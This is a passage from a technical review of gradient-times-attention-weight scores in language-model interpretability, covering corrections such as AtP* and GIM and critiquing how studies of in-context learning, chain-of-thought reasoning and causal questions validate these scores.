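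In the example, raising the weight on "Tom" from 0.001 to 0.9 means raising its score before the softmax by 9.1. The gradient at the starting weight is about 0.004, so attribution patching predicts a change in the loss of 9.1 × 0.004 = 0.036. The true change is 3.6, a hundred times larger. The estimate can also be too large. If the weight starts at 0.5 and the score rises by 10, a straight-line estimate gives a weight of 3, although a weight can't exceed 1.

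The AtP* method of Kramár and colleagues avoids the problem by computing the softmax exactly and using a straight line only for what comes after it. They run the model on the second prompt and store its queries and keys. They then combine each stored query with the original keys, or each stored key with the original queries, to get the weights A′ that the head would have produced. The estimate for one row is

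ΔL ≈ Σ_k (A′_k − A_k) G_k

This multiplies the exact change in each weight by the slope after the softmax. In a model whose loss is linear in the weights, it gives the correct answer of 3.6.

Recomputing every row separately for every key would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt's length. Kramár and colleagues reduce this to the square by using the fact that a new key at position j changes only one score in each row. The other weights keep their proportions, so the sum simplifies to

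ΔL ≈ (A′_j − A_j) / (1 − A_j) · (G_j − Ḡ)

Setting A′_j to 0 gives the earlier formula for masking, so the same function can estimate both knockouts and key replacements. Applying the repair to all the queries and keys in a model adds less compute than two forward passes.

Kramár and colleagues tested the repair on Pythia-12B, using one prompt about which country Barcelona is in and another about Beijing. Plain attribution patching ranked many queries and keys low even though they had large effects, and these were often ones that changed the attention weights considerably. With the repair, far fewer important components had low ranks. The improvement is clear, but the evidence is a plot of estimated against true ranks for this one pair of prompts, so it doesn't give a general rate of missed components.

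Cancellation is the other main cause of missed components. Suppose a component changes the loss by +5 directly and by −4.8 through a later layer, for a true effect of 0.2. If the second path is estimated at −5, the estimated total is zero. AtP* therefore repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute estimates. Blocking the layer on the indirect path gives an estimate of +5. In a model with 32 layers, the final estimate would be 5/31, or about 0.16, which is enough to move the component well up the ranking. For attention components averaged over many prompts, Kramár and colleagues recommend only the softmax repair, because cancellation tends to be specific to a prompt.

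A gradient-times-weight score doesn't need the repair for its own head, because it starts from the weights after the softmax. The score can still be far too low for an edge that acts through a saturated softmax in a later head, as in the earlier example with layers 10 and 20. AtP* doesn't fix this, because it recomputes only the softmax that the patched query or key feeds directly.

### Interventions that switch an edge on

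Some interventions can make an unused edge look important by sending attention along it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, studied this in distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction in a model's internal state and copies only the part of the state along that direction from a second input. They compared the effect of DAS with the effect of copying the whole state. Copying the whole state involves no training, so it shows what the network itself transmits from that place.

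Copying part of a state can raise attention even when copying all of it would not. Suppose the states at "Tom" on two inputs differ by Δ = (0, 2), and the head's score before the softmax rises by 10 for each unit of the first coordinate. Copying the whole state leaves this score unchanged, because the first coordinate is the same on both inputs. Copying only the part of Δ along the diagonal adds (1, 1), which raises the score by 10 and takes an attention weight of 0.001 to 0.96. Copying the rest of the difference, (−1, 1), as well would have cancelled this change.

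Tanyel and Ayvaz found large effects of this kind in Qwen2.5-0.5B when it judged whether a film review was positive or negative. Copying the whole state at the review's verb in layer 10 had 9% of the effect of replacing the whole input, while copying only the DAS direction had 86%. When they froze all later attention weights at their original values, nearly all of the excess disappeared in the pairs where the second review was negative.

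The comparison covered 18,221 places across six small models, each place being a region of a sentence at one layer. DAS had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole state at 16,489 of them. Freezing the attention weights removed 58% of DAS's total excess effect but only 10% of the total effect of copying the whole state. In these cases, the intervention shows that the model can be made to use an edge, not that it used the edge on the original input. A low gradient-times-weight score on the unmodified run would better describe what happened. The experiments covered whole states, so they don't measure how often this happens for any particular edge. Freezing the attention weights is still a useful check whenever an intervention makes a low-scoring edge look important.

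### Correcting for redundancy in later heads

Redundancy causes errors in earlier layers too. If all the positions that receive substantial attention have about the same slope c, then Ḡ is also about c, and A_j (G_j − Ḡ) is close to zero for each of them. Because the slopes after the softmax are still c, the edges from those positions can have large scores while the earlier components that directed attention to them receive almost no gradient.

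Edin and colleagues designed GIM to restore this gradient. GIM leaves the forward pass unchanged, so the model makes its usual prediction. For the backward pass, it recomputes the softmax at a temperature of 2, which means first dividing all the scores by 2. This spreads attention more evenly, so positions with different slopes get more weight and Ḡ moves away from c. If every position has the same slope, the gradient is zero at any temperature.

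Suppose a layer 20 head has weights of 0.4995 on each mention of "Anna" and 0.001 on the comma, with slopes of −2, −2 and 0. An edge in layer 10 adds 7 to the layer 20 score of one or both mentions. The table gives the rise in the loss when we remove the layer 10 edge. The last column omits the constant factor of ½ that comes from differentiating at a temperature of 2.

| The layer 10 edge supports | True rise | Ordinary gradient | Temperature of 2 |
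|---|---|---|---|
| Both mentions | 1.04 | 0.014 | 0.30 |
| One mention | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.15 |

The higher temperature makes the estimate much better when the edge supports both mentions but much worse when it supports only one. Edin and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. They write that the choice between joint and individual effects depends on the causal question, and that GIM assumes a change always affects all the interacting scores.

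GIM makes two other changes to the backward pass. It treats the scaling factor in each normalisation layer as a constant, because rescaling can partly compensate for a removed component. It also halves the gradient where the model multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, such as a query and a key. Without the halving, the product u × u would receive a gradient-times-input score of 2u², twice its actual value.

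Edin and colleagues tested how well GIM finds circuits, using a benchmark that keeps only the highest-scoring links between components and measures how well the model still performs. A circuit can score above 1 by leaving out harmful links. Over 11 combinations of model and task, GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 0.93 for attribution patching on links and 1.56 for a version that averages gradients between two inputs, which GIM beat in all 11. On a second measure, which ranks links by absolute score, GIM did about as well as the averaged gradients. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM's advantage comes from separating helpful links from harmful ones.

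They also removed each change in turn and measured the effect with a test that ranks input tokens and replaces them with spaces. The table shows their results averaged over five models and six datasets. Each number is the average share of the model's output lost as more tokens are replaced, so a good ranking has a high number in the first column and a low one in the second.

| Method | Replacing top-ranked tokens first | Replacing bottom-ranked tokens first |
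|---|---|---|
| Full GIM | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Without the higher temperature | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Without constant normalisation | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Without halved gradients | 0.36 | 0.60 |

Of GIM's three changes, the temperature change, which addresses redundancy in attention, made the least difference. GIM's good results on tokens are therefore mostly due to the other two changes, so those results are weak evidence that redundant attention is a major source of error. The temperature change could matter more for circuits, but this experiment tested only tokens.

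Zhang and Wang got much worse results when they used GIM to estimate the effects of single attention heads. On the five heads with the largest effects, GIM had significantly higher error than plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. For GPT-2 on the names task, the error was 54.7% with GIM and 18.1% with attribution patching. The exception was GPT-2 on the years task, where the error was 41.4% with GIM and 44.1% with attribution patching. GIM was also worse at identifying the most important heads in 17 of 18 comparisons. On factual prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, its top five included 24% of the true top five on average, compared with 46% for attribution patching.

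Zhang and Wang attribute the gap to GIM's goal, which is to find faithful circuits of links rather than to estimate the effect of one component. This fits the example above, where the method that came closer to the joint effect greatly overestimated the individual one. But it may not account for the whole gap. Their description of the GIM baseline mentions only the change to the softmax, so they may have tested it without the two changes that helped most in the token experiment. In a separate comparison across all heads in Pythia-410M, GIM had an error of 2.6%, compared with 4.4% for attribution patching and 2.9% for AtP*. GIM can evidently improve the estimate for a typical head while worsening the estimates for the most important heads.

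The ordinary gradient is the better default for ranking single attention edges, since the usual test removes one edge at a time. A second backward pass with GIM's changes could add candidates from earlier layers whose effects depend on redundant attention in later layers. Those candidates should be tested in groups, because removing them one at a time could make them look unimportant again.

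## Studies that rely on the score, and what their interventions show

Researchers have used gradient-times-weight scores to study how language models learn from examples in a prompt, reason in steps, and answer questions about causes. They usually average the scores over groups of edges, compare the groups, and intervene on the model to support their conclusions. These interventions can show that a group of edges or tokens matters, but they rarely test whether the scores rank individual edges correctly.

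### Label words as anchors

Wang and colleagues studied in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from a few examples in its prompt. For film reviews, the prompt contains one positive and one negative review, each followed by "Sentiment:" and a label word. It ends with a new review and "Sentiment:", and the model's next word is its answer. They proposed that the label words act as anchors. In their account, each label word collects information from the text before it in early layers, and the final position uses the label words to choose an answer in later layers.

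They computed the scores on GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. The four datasets covered sentiment in film reviews (SST-2), types of question (TREC), news topics (AGNews) and emotions in dialogue (EmoC). Each prompt had one example per class, and the results are averages over 1,000 test examples and five random seeds. In every layer, they took the mean score of three groups of edges:

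S_wp = mean of I(p, j) over each label position p and every earlier position j

S_pq = mean of I(q, p) over each label position p

S_ww = mean of I(i, j) over all other pairs with j before i

Here q is the final position, and I(i, j) is the absolute value of the sum, over heads, of the edge scores from j to i. S_wp fell with depth and S_pq came to dominate. Both usually exceeded the benchmark, S_ww.

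That benchmark is too easy to beat in the later layers because it mostly averages edges into earlier positions, whose scores must reach zero by the last layer. In the earlier example of a 50-token prompt with label words at positions 20 and 40, S_ww averages 1,165 edges, only 47 of which end at the final position. Even if all edges into the final position had the same score, S_pq would be about 25 times S_ww in the last layer. The mean score of the other edges into the final position would be a fairer benchmark.

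If the loss was cross-entropy on the correct label, the averages also mostly reflect prompts where the model was unsure or wrong. GPT2-XL was right on only 15% of EmoC examples and 52% on average across the datasets.

### Isolating the label words

To test the first half of the proposal, Wang and colleagues blocked all edges from earlier positions into the label words, so that each label word could attend only to itself. They did this in either the first five or the last five layers of GPT2-XL and GPT-J (6 billion parameters). As a control, they isolated random non-label words.

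They measured the effect in two ways. Label loyalty is how consistently the model chooses the same label with and without the isolation. Word loyalty compares the model's five most likely next words in the same two cases, dividing the number of words on both lists by the number on at least one. If four of the five words stay the same, word loyalty is 4/6, or 0.67.

Isolating the label words in the first five layers had the largest effect on both measures. Isolating them in the last five layers, or isolating random words, made little difference. The pattern was similar with two examples per class. It also held in LLaMA-33B when the label words for film reviews were the arbitrary letters A and B.

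The comparison with random words is stronger evidence than the small effect in late layers. The small effect is partly due to the architecture, because a change made at an earlier position in a late layer has few or no layers left in which to reach the final position.

The large effect in early layers could have more than one cause. In one AGNews example, the model's top five words were originally "World", "Technology", "Politics", "Israel" and "Human". After the isolation, they were a line break, "The", "Google", an end-of-text marker and "A". Word loyalty was zero, yet "World" was still the most likely of the four labels. Some of the drop in word loyalty may therefore come from losing the prompt's format, which calls for a label as the next word, rather than the content of its examples.

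Wang and colleagues describe setting the blocked entries of the attention matrix to 0 and don't mention rescaling the remaining weight, which, taken literally, is zeroing. The difference from masking is unusually large here because only one weight is left in each row. Suppose a label word has a weight of 0.05 on itself, the slope of the loss with respect to that weight is −1, and the label word's edges from other words have a total score of −0.4. Zeroing those edges should raise the loss by 0.4. Masking them would also raise the label word's weight on itself to 1, and the loss would then fall by an estimated 0.55. A replication should report results for both zeroing and masking.

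### Reading from the label words

Wang and colleagues supported the second half of the proposal mainly with a correlation. In each layer, they summed the attention weights from the final position to each label word over all heads, and used the totals to predict the model's own answer. They scored this prediction by AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher value than a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 means no relationship and 1 means perfect separation. The AUC-ROC approached 0.8 in the later layers.

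This result uses plain attention weights, so it doesn't test the gradient-times-weight score. It also doesn't establish whether attention to the word "Positive" contributes to the decision or results from it. The final position may already favour "Positive" because of the new review, and that may be why its query matches the key at that word.

Two applications in the same paper come closer to a causal test. In one, Wang and colleagues multiplied the attention from the final position to each label word by a learned factor, separate for each head and layer. Average accuracy rose from 51.9% to 68.6%, and accuracy on SST-2 rose from 61.3% to 90.1%. Changing these edges can clearly change the answer. But with two labels, GPT2-XL has 2,400 such factors, and Wang and colleagues trained them on only eight additional reviews. They compared the results with ordinary prompts containing one or up to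 five examples per class, but not with factors trained for other edges, so we can't tell whether intervening on label words works better than intervening elsewhere.

In the other application, they removed the examples from the prompt and kept only the stored internal states of some of the examples' words. The table gives label loyalty relative to the full prompt, averaged over the four datasets.

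| What the model keeps from the examples | GPT2-XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| States of label words and formatting | 79% | 89% |
| States of random words and formatting | 49% | 49% |
| The same, using the best of 20 random sets | 58% | 71% |
| Only the text of the labels and formatting | 51% | 53% |

The formatting consists of words such as "Review:" and "Sentiment:". Giving the model only the text of the labels and formatting, without the examples, led to much lower loyalty than keeping the states computed with the examples present, so those states must hold information from the examples. This is the paper's best evidence that the final position can get most of what it needs from the label words. The formatting was also necessary, because with only the label states the model favoured common words such as "the". The experiment keeps or removes whole positions, so it doesn't identify which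 edges carried the information.

### A group of edges and the order within it

The isolation experiment supports the claim that edges into label words matter as a group in early layers, but it doesn't test whether the score ranks those edges correctly. In the 50-token example, isolating two label words in five layers of GPT2-XL removes 58 edges from each of 125 heads, or 7,250 edges. If we shuffled the scores among these edges within each layer, ignoring the final step of summing over heads, S_wp would stay the same. The experiment's result would also stay the same, because it removes all of these edges regardless of their scores.

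The choice of group didn't depend much on the score either, since a researcher might have guessed without it that the words "Positive" and "Negative" were important in a sentiment prompt.

With a modest change, the isolation experiment could test the ranking. A researcher could sort the 7,250 edges by signed score, divide them into ten equal groups and zero one group at a time, then repeat the procedure with edges ranked by attention weight as a baseline. If the scores are accurate, the measured changes should follow the order of the groups' predicted effects.

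### Rules spread over several examples

*Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) examined whether information from the examples in a prompt ends up in one place. Earlier researchers had proposed that a model compresses the examples into a single "task vector" at the final position, so that copying this vector into a prompt with no examples would be enough for the model to perform the task.

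Zheng and colleagues compared two tasks in LLaMA-7B. In one, the model names a country's capital after examples such as "China->Beijing". In the other, it has to discover that strings shorter than six characters get a 0 and longer ones a 1. One example is often enough for the capital task, while the string task needs more than seven to exceed 80% accuracy.

They computed gradient-times-weight scores in layer 14 as a representative middle layer. In both tasks, the edges from the answers in the examples to the arrow at the end of the prompt had the highest scores. This comparison is only among edges into the same final position, so it avoids the problem with S_ww. Scores were higher for later examples in the capitals task, but not in the string task.

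The interventions replaced hidden states, not attention weights. Copying the state at the final arrow into a prompt without useful examples worked for capitals, but left accuracy near the 50% chance level for strings. Copying the states at the answer positions into a prompt whose examples had random answers restored much of the model's ability to classify strings. Zheng and colleagues concluded that each answer position holds part of the rule and that the model combines these parts, instead of storing the rule in one task vector.

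The table gives accuracy for their other tests. The averaged task vector is the mean over many prompts.

| Rule | Normal examples | Single task vector | Averaged task vector | Answer-position states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of strings made of two letters | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Length of strings made of all letters | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Whether a digit is at least 5 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
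| Whether y is at least x, 8 examples | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Whether y is at least x, 16 examples | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The answer-position states recovered between 43% and 71% of the normal prompt's advantage over chance. The paper claims that these states beat even the averaged task vector on all these tasks, but the averaged vector did slightly better on the digit rule.

Like Wang and colleagues, the study finds that positions holding labels carry information from the examples, but it also finds that the information can stay divided among those positions. The scores helped to locate these positions, and patching confirmed their importance. A researcher could check the ranking by resetting one answer position at a time and measuring whether later examples matter more for capitals, as their scores predict.

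### Using attention instead of the score

In *Don't Take Things Out of Context*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) used the score to study chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt's examples include written reasoning steps. They found that a model sometimes copies irrelevant details from an example. In one case, Llama-3-8B took an example's statement that each jar holds 160 quarters and used it in an unrelated problem.

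Yan and colleagues computed the scores at every output step, because an example can affect an early reasoning step without directly affecting the final answer. They then examined 180 wrong answers by hand and looked more closely at ten from each of four categories of error. In the cases of copied information, the distracting tokens had high scores on their edges to the output but had received little information from other tokens. They estimate that such tokens caused about 60% of the errors in the sample. This estimate comes from inspecting scores, not from removing the tokens' edges in each case.

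Running backpropagation at every step was too slow for the method they wanted to build, so they replaced the score with attention weights. They justified this with example plots in which the two looked very similar, but gave no correlation coefficient. They also argued that a high score often means a high weight, though attention sinks can have a high weight without a high score. They had to set the weight on the first token, a sink, to zero to make the attention plots readable.

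The final method chooses which edges into the output to block without ranking them. In each layer, it averages each example token's attention to itself over heads and compares this average with 1 divided by the token's position in its example. If the average is higher, the token has supposedly gathered little from its context, so the method blocks its edges to the output in that layer. It never blocks the first token of the prompt.

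With Llama-3-8B, accuracy rose from 40.9% to 46.9% on AQuA, a gain of 15 out of 254 mathematical problems, and from 70.3% to 71.2% on GSM8K, a larger set. With Llama-3-70B, the method solved one more AQuA problem and left GSM8K accuracy unchanged. In a test with Llama-3-8B, the method blocked about 16% of the example tokens, most often symbols such as the equals sign.

For comparison, Yan and colleagues blocked all edges from the examples to the output. This also reduced distraction, but it lowered accuracy on questions the model normally answered correctly and made the model less likely to write out its reasoning. Selective blocking avoided most of this damage, so it matters which tokens are blocked. But the method selected those tokens using attention weights, so the result is not evidence for the gradient-times-weight score.

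### Patterns in reasoning traces

*Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) applies the score to models that write a long chain of thought before a final summary. Its method, Step-Saliency, scores the edges into each generated token using that token's own loss. It takes absolute values before averaging over heads, divides each row by its total, and averages the result over pairs of reasoning steps. This gives a small map of how much each step draws on the question and earlier steps. Each token needs its own backward pass, so a 10,000-token trace takes 10,000 passes.

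The printed formula pairs the loss for token t with the attention row at position t. Since the model predicts token t from position t − 1, that row can't affect the loss, so every score would be zero. The code presumably uses row t − 1.

Xu and colleagues found two patterns that distinguished wrong answers from right ones in traces from GPT-OSS-20B, R1-Distill-32B and QwQ-32B. In the first, which they call Shallow Lock-in, the early layers of wrong traces had high scores within the current step and low scores for the question and earlier steps. In the second, Deep Decay, scores for the reasoning steps faded faster with depth, and the summary drew mostly on itself and the last few steps.

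Step length could produce part of the first pattern. If half of each row's score stays within a 50-token step, the average over that step's pairs is 0.5/50 = 0.01, and in a 25-token step it is 0.02. If wrong traces have shorter steps, they would appear more locked in even if their tokens depended on earlier steps just as much.

The maps also cover only edges into the position that makes each prediction, so they miss information that reaches the summary through intermediate positions. An early step can therefore score low even if information from it affects the summary.

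### Whether higher accuracy validates the score

Xu and colleagues built StepFlow to counter both patterns by changing the model as it generates text. In the lowest quarter of layers, StepFlow enforces a minimum share of attention on the question while the model reasons, and on the reasoning while the model writes the summary. For example, if the question has 2% of the attention, the current reasoning 90% and everything else 8%, StepFlow might change these shares to 15%, 77% and 8%, which multiplies every weight on the question by 7.5. In the top quarter of layers, StepFlow adds a small multiple of the previous step's average value vector to the hidden state at the start of the next step.

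StepFlow raised the accuracy of R1-Distill-32B on AIME25, a set of competition problems, from 54.9% to 66.7%. For GPT-OSS-20B at medium reasoning effort, accuracy rose from 62.0% to 64.5% with only the attention change, 64.0% with only the added vectors, and 69.2% with both. On AIME24 and AIME25 together, R1-Distill-32B improved by 6.8 points with StepFlow and by 1.2 points when it used about the same extra compute to write longer answers.

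StepFlow's gains are useful, but they don't validate the score, because StepFlow changes attention shares and hidden states without using gradients. It also multiplies all weights on the question by the same factor, so it would work identically if the scores ranked the question's tokens in the wrong order.

A low score for the question could also result from an earlier mistake. If a model makes an arithmetic error and then spends several steps developing the wrong result, those steps would draw little on the question, and redirecting attention to it might help the model recover. The accuracy gain would be real even though low attention to the question had not caused the error. Xu and colleagues write that the causal link "remains suggestive rather than formally proved".

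The paper offers three kinds of evidence that StepFlow's benefit comes specifically from addressing the problem it diagnoses. StepFlow's two parts help by different amounts on different benchmarks, but those differences are small. The gains were also largest when StepFlow used only the lowest and highest quarters of the layers, and they shrank when it was extended to a third or half of the layers at each end. Swapping the two parts, so that each acted at the opposite end of the model, would test the predicted layers more directly.

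The remaining evidence is that 72% of the corrected errors involved lost intermediate results or forgotten premises, and only 10–14% were conceptual. These figures don't show how often each kind of error was corrected. If 72% of all the model's errors involved lost results or forgotten premises, a method that fixed errors at random would produce about the same percentage.

The worked example of a correction doesn't support the case for StepFlow, because the unmodified model and StepFlow reach the same correct formula, which gives a temperature ratio of 0.83. That value is option C in the printed list, but the paper marks B as correct and credits StepFlow with choosing B.

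A test with random step boundaries is more informative. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it removed most of the gain.

| Model | Without StepFlow | Detected boundaries | Random boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-32B | 62.1% | 64.5% | 62.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 65.2% | 70.3% | 66.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 58.1% | 63.3% | 59.5% |

Xu and colleagues present this result as evidence that StepFlow tolerates errors in finding the boundaries. The result also suggests that the benefit depends on the structure of the reasoning and does not come only from disturbing the model. However, the experiment tests where to intervene, not how well the scores rank edges.

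StepFlow also changed the Step-Saliency maps as intended, with less dependence on the current step and more on the question. But attention weight is a factor in the score, so raising the question's weights tends to raise its scores automatically. A direct test would remove the highest-scoring step-to-step edges from correct traces and check whether the answer changes more often than after removing edges with similar weights but low scores.

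### Causal questions and dangerous scenes

Li and colleagues used the score to explain errors on their *METER* benchmark. Its multiple-choice questions ask what caused an event in a passage, what a new action would do, or what would have happened under different conditions. For 500 questions, the researchers marked the evidence and averaged the scores of edges from the evidence, the other text and the question to the option that Qwen3-4B chose. They also averaged the scores of edges from that option to the final position.

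On questions about causes, the value for edges from the evidence was 0.169 for correct answers and 0.125 for wrong ones. The value for edges from the other text was 0.095 for correct answers and 0.126 for wrong ones. Li and colleagues interpret this as distraction by irrelevant text. However, their five values add up to 1 in every condition, so an increase in one must lower others. The ratio of the evidence value to the other-text value is less affected by this constraint. It is 1.8 for correct answers and 1.0 for wrong ones, which supports their description of the pattern.

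The explanation is less certain because the chosen option differs between right and wrong answers. In 55% of Qwen3-4B's errors on these questions, it chose a true but irrelevant statement from the passage. Such an option often repeats words from the irrelevant text, which could raise the scores of edges between the option and that text even if those edges didn't cause the mistake.

Li and colleagues also call reliance on the passage negligible for questions about new actions and different conditions, though "weaker" would be more accurate. The evidence value for correct answers about new actions was 0.114, which is lower than 0.169 but still almost four times the average for the remaining pairs of tokens.

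They report using attention masking as an additional check on whether the evidence has a causal effect. Masking can show whether the evidence matters as a group, which is the same kind of claim as in the label-word study. In another experiment, they added the evidence to the prompt as a separate part, which raised accuracy by 2.5 to 4.6 points. Adding it highlights the relevant text, so it could help even if the scores had misidentified the cause of the errors.

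In *Combining Hierarchical Cognitive Process with Process Supervision for Interpretable Scene Safety Understanding*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge danger from a written description of a scene. Each model labels every clause as negative, neutral or positive for safety, then chooses one of five risk levels. Jiang and colleagues computed the scores for five fine-tuned models, including Llama2-7B, and concluded that the clause labels act as anchors.

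When Jiang and colleagues compared only edges into the final prediction, the clause labels led only in the middle layers. The words that introduce the answer, such as "Final risk level:", led in both early and late layers, with 60–80% of the total. This supports a role for the labels in the middle layers, but not dominance near the end of the model. In another of their comparisons, the labels' share of the scores approaches 1 in the last layers, but that comparison has the same flaw as the one with S_ww, because most of the competing edges end at earlier positions.

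They also added up the attention on each kind of label (negative, neutral and positive) and trained a small model to predict the risk level from the totals. Its AUC-ROC was above 0.7 in most layers. A scene with many negative labels would have a high negative total even if attention were spread evenly, and it would probably also be dangerous. The result could therefore come from the number of labels of each kind instead of how attention is distributed among them.

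Jiang and colleagues applied the blocking method from the label-word study. When they blocked information flow, the model occasionally answered with a word outside the five risk levels. They conclude that the introductory words limit the answer to valid categories. This is evidence about the role of those words as a group, but it doesn't test the ranking of edges from the clause labels.

### What each intervention establishes

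| Study | Model | Quantity scored | Intervention | What the intervention establishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT2-XL; GPT-J for interventions | Mean scores of edges into and out of label words | Blocking edges into label words; keeping only label and formatting states | Early edges into label words matter as a group, and their positions hold much of the examples' information |
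| Zheng and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | Edges from example answers to the final arrow | Copying hidden states at answer positions | Answer positions carry part of the rule |
| Yan and colleagues | Mainly Llama-3-8B | Edges from example tokens to each output token | Blocking tokens selected by attention to themselves | Blocking these tokens can improve accuracy |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-OSS, R1-Distill and QwQ models | Normalised scores between reasoning steps | Redirecting attention and adding vectors to hidden states | These changes can improve accuracy |
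| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Edges from parts of the prompt to the chosen option | Masking attention; adding the evidence to the prompt | Masking can test the evidence as a group; highlighting it improves accuracy |
| Jiang and colleagues | Five fine-tuned models | Edges into clause labels and the final prediction | Blocking information flow | Introductory words help to keep the answer within the valid categories |
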